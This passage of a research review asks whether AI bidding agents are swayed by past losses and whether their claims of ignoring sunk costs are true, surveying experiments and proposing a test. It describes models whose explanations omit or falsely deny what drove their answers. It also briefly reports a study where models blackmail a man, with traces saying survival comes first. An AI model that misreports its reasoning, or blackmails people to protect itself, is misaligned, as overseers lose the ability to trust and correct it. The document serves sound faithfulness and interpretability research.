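The models in these two surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are not necessarily less biased. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran many economic and psychological experiments on several families of models. Large advanced models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is. In tasks about preferences, models answered more like people as they became larger or more advanced. If a sunk-cost bias is a kind of preference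 (a dislike of quitting after a loss, as L represents it), then larger or newer models might show it even if a small or old one did not.

Bini and colleagues also found that telling models to decide rationally reduced their biases. An operator's prompt may therefore determine whether past losses affect a model's bid.

### Investing in a failing division

The best-known evidence of escalation in a model comes from Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. They ran 6,500 trials of a classic investment exercise with o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. In the exercise, a company gives one of its two divisions $10 million for research. Five years later, after that division's results have improved or worsened, the company has another $20 million to divide between the two. People who made the first investment themselves tend to put more into that division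 if it has done badly.

The model's behaviour changed drastically from one set-up to another.

| Set-up | What differed between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Who made the first investment, and how the division did | It gave a failing division about $5 million of the $20 million |
| The model advises a vice-president | How the division did, and what he planned | It backed more money for a failing division in none of 500 cases |
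| Two models discuss the decision | Whether they were equals or one had the final say | Equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, and pairs with a leader in 46.2% |
| The model plays an executive under heavy pressure | Nothing | It gave the failing division 68.95% of $50 million on average |

None of these comparisons varies the amount already spent, which was always $10 million in the first three set-ups. The experiments can therefore show that a model sometimes persists with a failing division, but not that it does so because of the money already spent.

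When o4-mini decided alone, it gave the division that had already received money $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first investment, it gave $14.19 million and $5.18 million. The model thus gave slightly less after a failed investment if it was responsible for that investment, whereas people tend to give more. But the prompt told the model to base its decision on future earnings, which amounts to telling it to ignore sunk costs. The result shows that o4-mini can follow that instruction and provides little evidence of what it does without one.

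These averages give a rough estimate of the missing comparison if we assume that the other division did well whenever the funded one did badly, and equally well. A model that ignored past funding would then give the successful division the same amount in both cases, so the funded division's averages for doing well and doing badly would add up to $20 million. The actual totals are $19.06 million when the model had made the first investment and $19.37 million when it had not. On that assumption, o4-mini leaned very slightly away from the division that had already received money. That may have been sensible, since a division that has just received $10 million for research may need less.

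As an adviser, the model never supported a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division. This is not clear evidence that it resisted escalation, because it also backed him only 12.6 per cent of the time when he wanted to move the money elsewhere. When the division had done well, the model supported continuing in 5.6 per cent of cases and switching away in 85.8 per cent, although when deciding alone it had given most of the money to a successful division. The past investment was the same in both set-ups, so something else must account for the difference, and the experiment does not show what.

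The most striking difference, 99.2 against 46.2 per cent, came from discussions between two models. Both groups faced the same failing division and past investment, and the models exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision, so the difference must come from how they shared authority. Two models with equal authority that have to agree may settle on whatever one of them proposes first, and the earlier investment gives them an obvious proposal. Past spending could still contribute by making that proposal attractive, but the experiment cannot show how much.

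Discussion appears to have made escalation more likely than it was for a single model. When o4-mini had made the first investment itself and the division did badly, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million in 500 trials, so it never escalated, if escalation means giving the failing division more than half. However, the published figures for the pairs are inconsistent. The average share for one of the divisions is listed as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which should average about 0.73, but the overall average is listed as 0.487. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution until somebody has checked them against the data.

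The last set-up is the weakest evidence about sunk costs, although it produced a lot of escalation. The model played a finance executive who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. His stock options depended on the division, so he had a financial reason to support it regardless of the money already spent. The prompt also included an instruction to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs. If the model counted past spending because of that instruction, it was not showing a bias of its own. There was also no comparison group without these pressures.

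The model moved money away from failure in the first set-up, where the prompt directed it towards future earnings, and towards failure in the last, where the prompt directed it towards its past and its reputation. This suggests that if an operator tells a bidding agent to "protect the investment we have already made", the agent may do so. If it then said that it had ignored sunk costs, both of its claims would probably be false.

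### Agents that persist after dead ends

Agents that search for information showed a result closer to the human bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested how often an agent changed its strategy after a history of failed searches. The experimenters wrote this history themselves, including both the searches and their results. For comparison, they gave the agent a history of neutral documents.

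Eight of the nine models that completed every condition changed strategy significantly less often after the dead ends than after the neutral history. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and larger for Alibaba's Qwen model, which showed much of the effect after only two dead ends.

A dead end should be a reason to try something else, so persisting with a failing approach looks like escalation. The comparison with neutral documents also shows that having a history cannot by itself explain the drop. But the agents in these experiments had put in effort and lost no money. A simpler explanation than attachment to that effort is that language models learn to continue patterns in text, so an agent whose record shows the same kind of search several times may repeat it. Under either explanation, the agent's independence claim would be false, because its past actions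 would have affected its next one. The explanation still matters for the remedy, since a reminder to ignore sunk costs might not stop an agent from repeating a pattern.

The contrast with Bose's zeros may come from how the past appears in the prompt. In a business exercise, the earlier investment is a single sentence that a model trained on economics textbooks can easily recognise as a trap. A search record shows the agent what it has been doing and never mentions a cost. A bidding agent usually sees a record of its own earlier bids, so in this respect it may be more like the search agents. Nobody has tested whether the resemblance extends to its bids.

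### Bids in a dollar auction

Broadley and Huang tested language models in Shubik's auction at a weekend research event in October 2023 (*Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*). Pairs of GPT-3.5 agents took turns sending messages and bidding in steps of five cents. Of the 50 games run with the final prompts, 20 never finished, mostly because the agents kept talking without bidding. The first player won 21 of the other 30 games and the second won nine. The agents rarely bid more than a dollar.

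These low bids don't prove that the agents ignored sunk costs. The final prompt suggested that they might form agreements, and many tried. In 11 conversations that Broadley and Huang read closely, six agents or pairs tried to share the winnings, and two clearly succeeded. Others tried to set a maximum bid, pay a rival not to bid, or keep the bids low. When bidding stops at 30 cents because two bidders have made a deal, we can't tell from it how either would act after a loss.

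Earlier prompts led the agents to play differently. When the researchers told the agents to calculate what they could gain or lose from each action, one game ended with a winning bid of 30 cents, and three never began because an agent judged the possible losses too large, before it had any sunk costs. When a prompt told the agents that they wanted to win and could collude or deceive, two games ended at 25 cents. These are very few games, played by a model that is long out of date, but the results fit the evidence from business decisions that the prompt can matter a great deal.

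The pilot games, in which a human played the rival, are more revealing about past losses. GPT-3.5 opened at ten cents, kept raising until it reached a dollar, then stopped and lost the dollar. It did exactly the same when the researchers asked it to play again, and much the same in three more games with a clearer description of the rules.

Someone who ignores sunk costs has no special reason to stop bidding at a dollar, the value of the prize. A rival who keeps bidding is a good reason to stop at some point, but it would be a coincidence if that point were always a dollar. The model seems to have compared its total bid with the dollar, which is the crude habit imagined earlier. If so, it quit because of the money it had already committed.

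In their informal trial, Broadley and Huang also told GPT-3.5 how much it had lost in previous games, but they say this did not seem to help it avoid further losses. After the last game, the model declined to play again and explained that luck had not been on its side. This sounded like something a person might say after losing money, but it was wrong, because, as Broadley and Huang point out, luck had little to do with the losses.

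In all of these games, a bidder's past losses rose together with the price, the number of raises its rival had answered and the length of the conversation, so any of these could have led it to stop.

### The missing auction evidence

Little has happened since to fill the gap. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games and found none on all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays, whether or not he wins. The dollar auction is a close relative in which only the top two bidders pay. So no one has measured how a model's sunk-cost bias in such an auction compares with the bias Augenblick found in people.

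Teo's theory would predict a small bias in familiar games. According to the theory, people make characteristic mistakes because they can't carry out the full calculation, whereas a model can retrieve the solution from textbooks it has read. In a game whose solution isn't in the textbooks, the model would make different mistakes from people's. The theory fits Bose's zeros for the textbook scenario. It fits the zeros for invented projects less well, unless the model recognised the familiar problem under the new names. GPT-3.5's tendency to stop at a dollar is also harder to explain, because the dollar auction is in many textbooks, although an old model may have failed to retrieve the answer.

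Records from other auctions might offer some indirect evidence. In the sealed-bid experiments by Shah and colleagues, each model bidder saw its earlier bids, the prices and its own profits before it bid again. In a second-price auction, a bidder that bids above its value can win at a loss, and in the next round that loss is sunk. A researcher could check whether bids change after such a loss. But the loss also shows the bidder that it bid too high, so a lower bid in the next round may reflect learning. There may also be few losses to examine, since the models in those auctions bid too low more often than too high.

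## How to check the statement against bids across varied prompts

Nobody seems to have tested a bidder's sunk-cost statement by varying both the amount lost and the stated thought. For other decisions, researchers have developed ways to compare the prompt details that change a model's answer with those its explanation cites.

### Comparing the reasons cited with the details that matter

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who liked helping people and was good at solving problems. The model preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

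Their full method does this for every detail of a question:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, meaning separate pieces of information such as the applicants' ages.
2. The helper rewrites the question once or twice for each concept, removing that piece of information or giving it another value, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with explanations.
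4. The researchers estimate how far each change shifts the answers. They pool similar concepts across questions, because 50 answers give a rough estimate.
5. The helper reads the explanations and judges which concepts they imply had influenced the answer.

Matton and colleagues call the shift in step 4 the causal concept effect, CE. For one changed value, it is

CE = sum over answers of P(answer, changed) × ln[P(answer, changed) ÷ P(answer, original)],

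and they average this over the changed values. It is zero if the change makes no difference. If a bidder raises half the time, and a larger loss makes it raise 80 per cent of the time, the effect is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that treat the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts, so it is high when the model mostly cites the things that matter.

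In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. Asked which man is generally incompetent, GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. In its explanations, it always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to judge when a question mentions social groups, but the only reason it gave was that the evidence was ambiguous. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.34.

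They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing examinations. The brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank these models, all of which are now old, but the individual cases are more informative. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a treatment for a cheerleader who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on its choice (0.32), but it never cited this. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

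The method needs changes to work with bids. CE doesn't measure the direction of a change, so a loss that moves a model from raising 50 per cent of the time to 80 scores the same as one that moves it from 50 to 20. It also treats each amount as a separate category, so moving every bid from $40 to $41 counts as much as moving every bid from $40 to $80. For bids in dollars, the change in the average bid is a better measure.

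### What counts as a mention

In older work, experimenters insert a single word into a question and, if the answer changes, check whether the new explanation contains that word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, noticed that a model could pass this check by repeating the whole question in its explanation, since every inserted word would then appear. They proposed using a correlation instead, to test whether explanations mention the inserted word more often when it changes the answer than when it doesn't.

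This changed the conclusion about Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. On a set of common-sense questions, its explanations left out 24 per cent of the words that had changed its answer, which was better than the 29 per cent on a set of sentence pairs. But the correlation was 0.08 for the common-sense questions, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. On the common-sense questions, the model repeated most inserted words whether or not they changed its answer.

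Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, later tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. Matton and colleagues found the highest score in the weakest of their three models, but their intervals are so wide that this hardly contradicts the later result. The later study also found a weakness in the correlation: it depends on how common influential words are. Suppose a model mentions 80 per cent of the words that matter and 20 per cent of those that don't. The correlation is 0.60 if half the words matter but only 0.31 if one in twenty does. Two bidders with equally informative explanations could therefore get different scores because losses sway one of them more often.

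### When the explanation is a denial

These measures treat an explanation that mentions a factor, or implies that it mattered, as a claim that the factor influenced the answer. But a model that says it is avoiding sunk costs is denying that past losses influenced its bid. If such denials are accurate, they should be most common where past losses affect bids least, so frequent mentions of sunk costs should go with a small effect.

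Published methods would score a false denial differently. Suppose an $80 loss raised a model's bid, but the model wrote "I ignored the $80 I had already lost". Siegel and colleagues' program searches for the inserted words, so it would find the $80 and count the sentence as disclosing the influence. Matton and colleagues' helper looks for concepts that the explanation implies were influential, so it would not count the loss as disclosed. That would lower the faithfulness score, but the score would not distinguish a false denial from silence about the loss.

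A false denial would be most likely to go undetected under the method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which searches for influences that models fail to mention. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications in paired versions that differed in a religious detail. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the religious detail changed the decision, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited it. In one pair, the model called an applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed the same debts in the other. A bidder could adjust its estimate of a rival in the same way.

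Arcuschin and colleagues count a model as having mentioned an influence even if it dismisses that influence as "not a factor". This makes sense for their purpose, because the reader at least learns that the issue came up. But if a bidding model regularly denied being swayed by its losses, their method would not list this as a hidden bias, even if every denial were false.

A test of sunk-cost statements therefore needs separate labels for explanations that cite past losses as a reason, deny their influence or don't mention them. In the earlier made-up example, losses swayed 20 of a model's 100 bids, and in the worst case it wrote the statement for 12 of those and for 40 of the other 80. The correlation between the statement and being swayed is 0.08. This would count as slightly faithful on Siegel and colleagues' measure, but it is slightly misleading because the model denied the influence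 of losses more often when they had swayed its bid. If the model wrote the statement after every bid, the correlation would be undefined.

Asking the model for a prediction can also avoid the labels. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models edit a text so that they would give the opposite answer, then showed them the edited text in a new conversation to see whether they did. Llama 2 70B passed this check for film reviews but not for the other tasks. Similarly, one could ask a model that bid $56 after losing $80 what it would have bid after losing nothing. If it says $56 but bids $40 in a new conversation with no loss, it was wrong to claim that the loss didn't affect its bid.

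Madsen and colleagues used several prompt wordings. They note that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, because another wording might have produced an accurate explanation. They still consider failure on a single wording a serious problem, since ordinary users won't try six different wordings.

### A proposed test for bidders

The following test is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. A model bids once, in secret, for an item worth $80 to it. The higher bid wins and the winner pays what it bid. The prompt says that the only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $80. A bid of b dollars then wins with probability b ÷ 80 and earns on average

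(b ÷ 80) × (80 − b),

which is largest at b = 40, where it is $20.

The prompt also says that the model has already paid a nonrefundable entry fee of $0, $20, $40 or $80. A lottery set the fee, so the amount carries no information about the item or the rival, and the rival will never learn it. Whatever the fee was, the model has $100 left to bid with. Its prospects are the same in all four cases, so a bidder that ignores sunk costs should bid the same amount each time.

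Now suppose that coming away with nothing feels worse by L times the fee, as quitting did in the dollar auction. The bidder loses with probability 1 − b ÷ 80, so it acts as if it were maximising

(b ÷ 80) × (80 − b) − (1 − b ÷ 80) × L × fee,

and its bid is 40 + L × fee ÷ 2. With L = 0.4, the four bids are $40, $44, $48 and $56.

In the dollar auction, a small L often made no difference to the choice. A small L is easier to detect here because the bids on either side of the best one are almost as good. Offering $42 instead of $40 costs the bidder five cents on average, compared with $3.20 for offering $56, so even a weak influence can move the bid. This should help avoid the problem in Bose's experiment, where the right answer may have been too obvious for past spending to change it.

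A capable model may recognise a textbook problem, though, and answer $40 every time. The experimenters should then replace the statement about the rival with a list of the rival's past bids, using the same list for every fee, so that the model has to estimate its own chances of winning.

The prompts would vary in three other ways:

- **Wording.** Each prompt comes in 28 paraphrases, with different items and different words for the fee.
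- **Naming the fallacy.** Half the prompts mention the sunk-cost fallacy and half do not, much as Bose's prompts did or did not name the psychology experiment.
- **Explanation.** The model gives only a bid, or explains its reasoning and then bids, or bids and then explains.

With four fees, this makes 24 conditions, each using all 28 paraphrases. Every bid comes from a new conversation, so the model cannot match it to an earlier bid.

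Only the prompts that don't name the fallacy can show what the model does without being prompted to think of it. Naming the fallacy also may not have the intended effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that instructions against bias made three models slightly less accurate on a group of judgement biases that includes sunk costs. When Matton and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, their explanations became no more faithful, and in some cases less.

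Asking for an explanation can affect the bid even when the explanation comes afterward, because the model reads the request before it bids. Comparing these bids with bids made without the request would show whether it does. For the bids without reasoning, the experimenters also have to make sure that a reasoning model has properly ended its reasoning before they read its bid. This step initially misled Khaleti and colleagues.

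The fee also puts a number into the prompt, and the model might anchor on it as it would on any large number. To check for this, the test needs some extra prompts in which 80 is the item's lot number and the fee is zero. If bids rise there too, the number itself may be raising them, rather than the loss. The model's claim that its bid was independent of the loss would still be false, because the bid would change with the size of the fee, but a reminder about sunk costs might not help.

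### Three patterns the bids could form

The table gives average bids for three imaginary models. Model A bids the same in every condition. Model B bids the same with or without reasoning, and writes the sunk-cost statement whenever it gives an explanation. Model C writes the statement too, but its bids depend on whether it reasons first.

| Amount lost | Model A | Model B | Model C, bid only | Model C, reasoning first |
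|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| $20 | $40 | $44 | $44 | $40.50 |
| $40 | $40 | $48 | $48 | $41 |
| $80 | $40 | $56 | $56 | $42 |

Model A's claim that its bids don't depend on past losses holds, at least for these prompts and for losses up to $80. Its claim that thinking about sunk costs led to those bids looks doubtful, because it bids $40 even when it writes no reasoning. The reasoning seems to have no effect here, although it might still matter in an auction where the model wouldn't bid soundly without it.

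Model B's claim that it ignored its losses is false, because its bid rises by $16 as the losses grow. The claim would also be false if the bid fell to $30, since the model would then be overcorrecting.

Having model C write its reasoning first removes $14 of the $16 rise. The reasoning clearly affects the bid, but it contains more than the sunk-cost statement. A model that writes out the formula for expected profit has already left the fee out of its calculation, whether or not it comments on sunk costs.

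### Why counting mentions misleads

Whatever leads model C to mention sunk costs in its trace may also affect its bid, which would confound a comparison of its bids in runs with and without the mention.

Suppose another model has lost $80 in every run. In half the runs it works through the formula and bids $42, and in the other half it guesses and bids $56. It mentions sunk costs in 80 per cent of the formula runs and 20 per cent of the guessing runs, and the remark never changes a bid. The average bid is $44.80 with the remark and $53.20 without it. An observer comparing these averages would conclude that the remark lowered bids by $8.40, but the whole difference arises because the model used the formula more often in the runs with the remark.

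The error can also go the other way. A model might bid $40 after losing nothing and $56 after losing $80. It might also mention sunk costs in 10 per cent of the runs without a loss and 90 per cent of the runs with one, because only the latter have a sunk cost to mention. If the two kinds of run are equally common, its bids average $54.40 with the remark and $41.60 without, so the remark seems to make the model bid more.

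Comparing only runs with the same loss removes the second error but not the first. Because the experimenters chose the losses at random, they can attribute differences in bids between losses to the losses themselves. To attribute a difference in bids to the sentence, they also have to choose at random which traces contain it.

### Replacing the sunk-cost sentence

The experimenters can take a trace that model C wrote after losing $80 and cut it off just before the sunk-cost sentence. They then add one of three sentences at random: the original, a neutral one such as "The auction closes at noon", or the opposite, "I must win back what I have lost". The model then writes the rest of the trace and bids.

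If the bid stays at about $42 with the neutral sentence, the rest of the reasoning was enough to keep it low. If it rises to $56, the original sentence accounted for the whole $14 difference, and if it rises to $49, the sentence accounted for half. The experimenters should repeat this in traces where the model has lost nothing. If the original sentence lowers those bids too, it makes the model more cautious in general rather than specifically removing the influence of losses.

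Lanham and colleagues edited traces in a similar way when they inserted mistakes, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a stated motive. It used a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Some traces contained sentences that sound like the reason for the blackmail, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each of four models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and had the model write 100 new continuations from each sentence.

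Removing the sentences about survival barely changed what the models did. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the remarks about survival were probably justifications and did little to cause the blackmail. This is the closest the evidence comes to testing whether a sentence about sunk costs affects a model's bid.

Experiments by Macar and colleagues also show why simply replacing a sentence can mislead. Sentences the researchers wrote had small, unstable effects, and the models often ignored or soon overwrote them. Sentences the model itself produced at the same point in the trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A deleted thought can also come back a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed away, which took one to four rounds for the remarks about survival. Without this step, an experimenter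 might delete "the $80 is gone either way", see no change in the bid and conclude that the thought had no effect, even though the model had written it again in other words.

However, resampling partly brings back the problem with counting mentions. If the experimenters keep only the continuations in which the thought never returns, the model again influences which traces lack it, and those may be the ones with careless reasoning. Handwritten sentences avoid this because the experimenters assign them at random, but they may read oddly in the middle of a trace. Using both methods would be sensible, with the most trust placed in results on which they agree.

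### How many bids the test needs

A model's bids vary from run to run, so a small effect is easy to miss. Suppose they have a standard deviation of $10 (a measure of how far they typically fall from their average) and the experimenters want to detect a difference of $2 between two conditions. If they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, each condition needs

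2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 2)² = 392 bids.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. The formula gives 14 bids for each of the 28 paraphrases, and 9,408 for the whole test. Large effects need far fewer. Seven bids per condition would be enough to detect model B's $16 rise, and about 16 would be enough to detect the $14 reduction in model C's rise when it reasons.

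The calculation assumes that a loss has much the same effect in every paraphrase. If the effect varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of $4, using only 28 paraphrases adds about $0.76 of uncertainty to the average effect, slightly more than the $0.71 from the randomness of the bids. Collecting more bids from the same paraphrases would not reduce the $0.76, so the experimenters would do better to write more paraphrases.

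Researchers should also look at each paraphrase separately, because an average change of zero could combine a $4 rise in half of the bids with a $4 fall in the other half. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, similarly compares an explanation of a single answer with what affected that answer, and a general explanation with average effects. A statement about avoiding sunk costs is about a single bid, so a model that wrote it for all these paraphrases would be wrong each time, even though the average change is zero.

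The difference between conditions can be non-significant even when the data are compatible with a large effect of past losses. For example, with 20 bids in each condition and an observed difference of $1, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −$5 to $7.

To support a claim that bids don't depend on past losses, the experimenters have to say in advance how small a difference between conditions they would regard as negligible. If they choose $2, they can call the bids equivalent only when the confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90 per cent interval, lies entirely between −$2 and $2. With 392 bids in each condition, the observed difference would have to be less than about $0.82 in either direction. If past losses had no effect, about 430 bids per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of meeting this standard.

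The margin should depend on what an error would cost. A $2 rise costs this bidder only five cents an auction, so an operator might well accept it. Model C should still not pass, because its true rise of $2 is on the boundary. Passing also would not show how a model bids after larger losses. If the effect grew in proportion to the loss, a model that bid $2 too much after losing $80 would bid $20 too much after losing $800, at a cost of $5 an auction.

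### What edited text cannot settle

If replacing the sentence doesn't change the bid, the model may still have set its losses aside internally before it wrote anything. The sentence would then be accurate, even though writing it had no effect on the bid. Experiments that only change the text can't distinguish this from a habit of bidding without processing the losses at all.

A loss can also influence parts of a trace that never mention it. Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Usually no single sentence caused this, because the hint had influenced many small steps. For instance, the model wrote "Wait",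 which it often uses when it starts to reconsider, 30 per cent less often with a hint.

A past loss might make the model a little too hopeful about its rival at several points in its reasoning trace. The experimenters could copy a trace written after an $80 loss into a prompt with no loss, leaving out any mention of the fee. If the bid stayed near $56, the loss must have affected it through the written reasoning. If the bid fell to $40, the loss probably affected it in some way that the trace doesn't show.

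Researchers would have to look inside the model to study that route. They could search for a pattern of internal activity that varies with the amount lost, set it to its value for a loss of $0 while leaving the $80 loss in the prompt, and see whether the bid falls. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) presents a way to edit quantities that vary by degree. The paper applies it to how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the edits changed which structures the models preferred. Amounts of money also vary by degree, so the method might work for losses too.

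Finding the pattern would not be enough, because even an unbiased bidder must represent the $80 somewhere to write that it ignored it. Zhou and colleagues found signals that a model could have used to learn from its prompt but that had no effect on its output. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers used internal activity to predict how settled an agent was on its next action, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet when they altered that activity to bring about a particular action, they succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than random changes did. They warn that the activity may still matter, because a different kind of alteration might have worked.

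Deliberate changes to a model's internal state must be compared with random ones, since any large disturbance can alter a bid. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a paper on controlling which language a model writes in, makes its random changes the same size as the deliberate ones. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues looked for the internal direction that corresponds to each group of biases in two large models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and subtracted it. For the group that includes sunk costs, biased answers fell by about 28 per cent. But subtracting random directions reduced bias too, and across the groups the deliberately chosen directions did only 1.6 per cent better. Qwen also lost up to 19 percentage points on unrelated tests.

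Huang and colleagues had trouble identifying the bias. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's internal activity on biased prompts from its activity on unbiased ones. It was right more than 99 per cent of the time, but it was detecting the instruction against bias that they had added to the unbiased prompts. They then added advice to both sets of prompts, recommending a rule of thumb in one and warning against it in the other. The classifier was still almost always right, but it may only have been detecting the advice. A classifier for past losses could similarly detect the number 80 or the word "fee" instead of the loss. The lot-number prompts would help to catch this error.

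Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect internal activity with explanations most directly, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They used a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, which they treat as concepts. They compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a reasoning trace. Deleting the shared concepts greatly lowered the probability of the answer, while deleting the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect, and some of the concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

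The most telling experiment on a bidder would set its internal record of the past loss to zero, both with the sentence "ignore sunk costs" in its trace and with that sentence replaced. If the sentence keeps past losses out of the bid, zeroing the record should hardly change model C's bid while the sentence is there, but should lower it from $56 to about $40 when the sentence is replaced.
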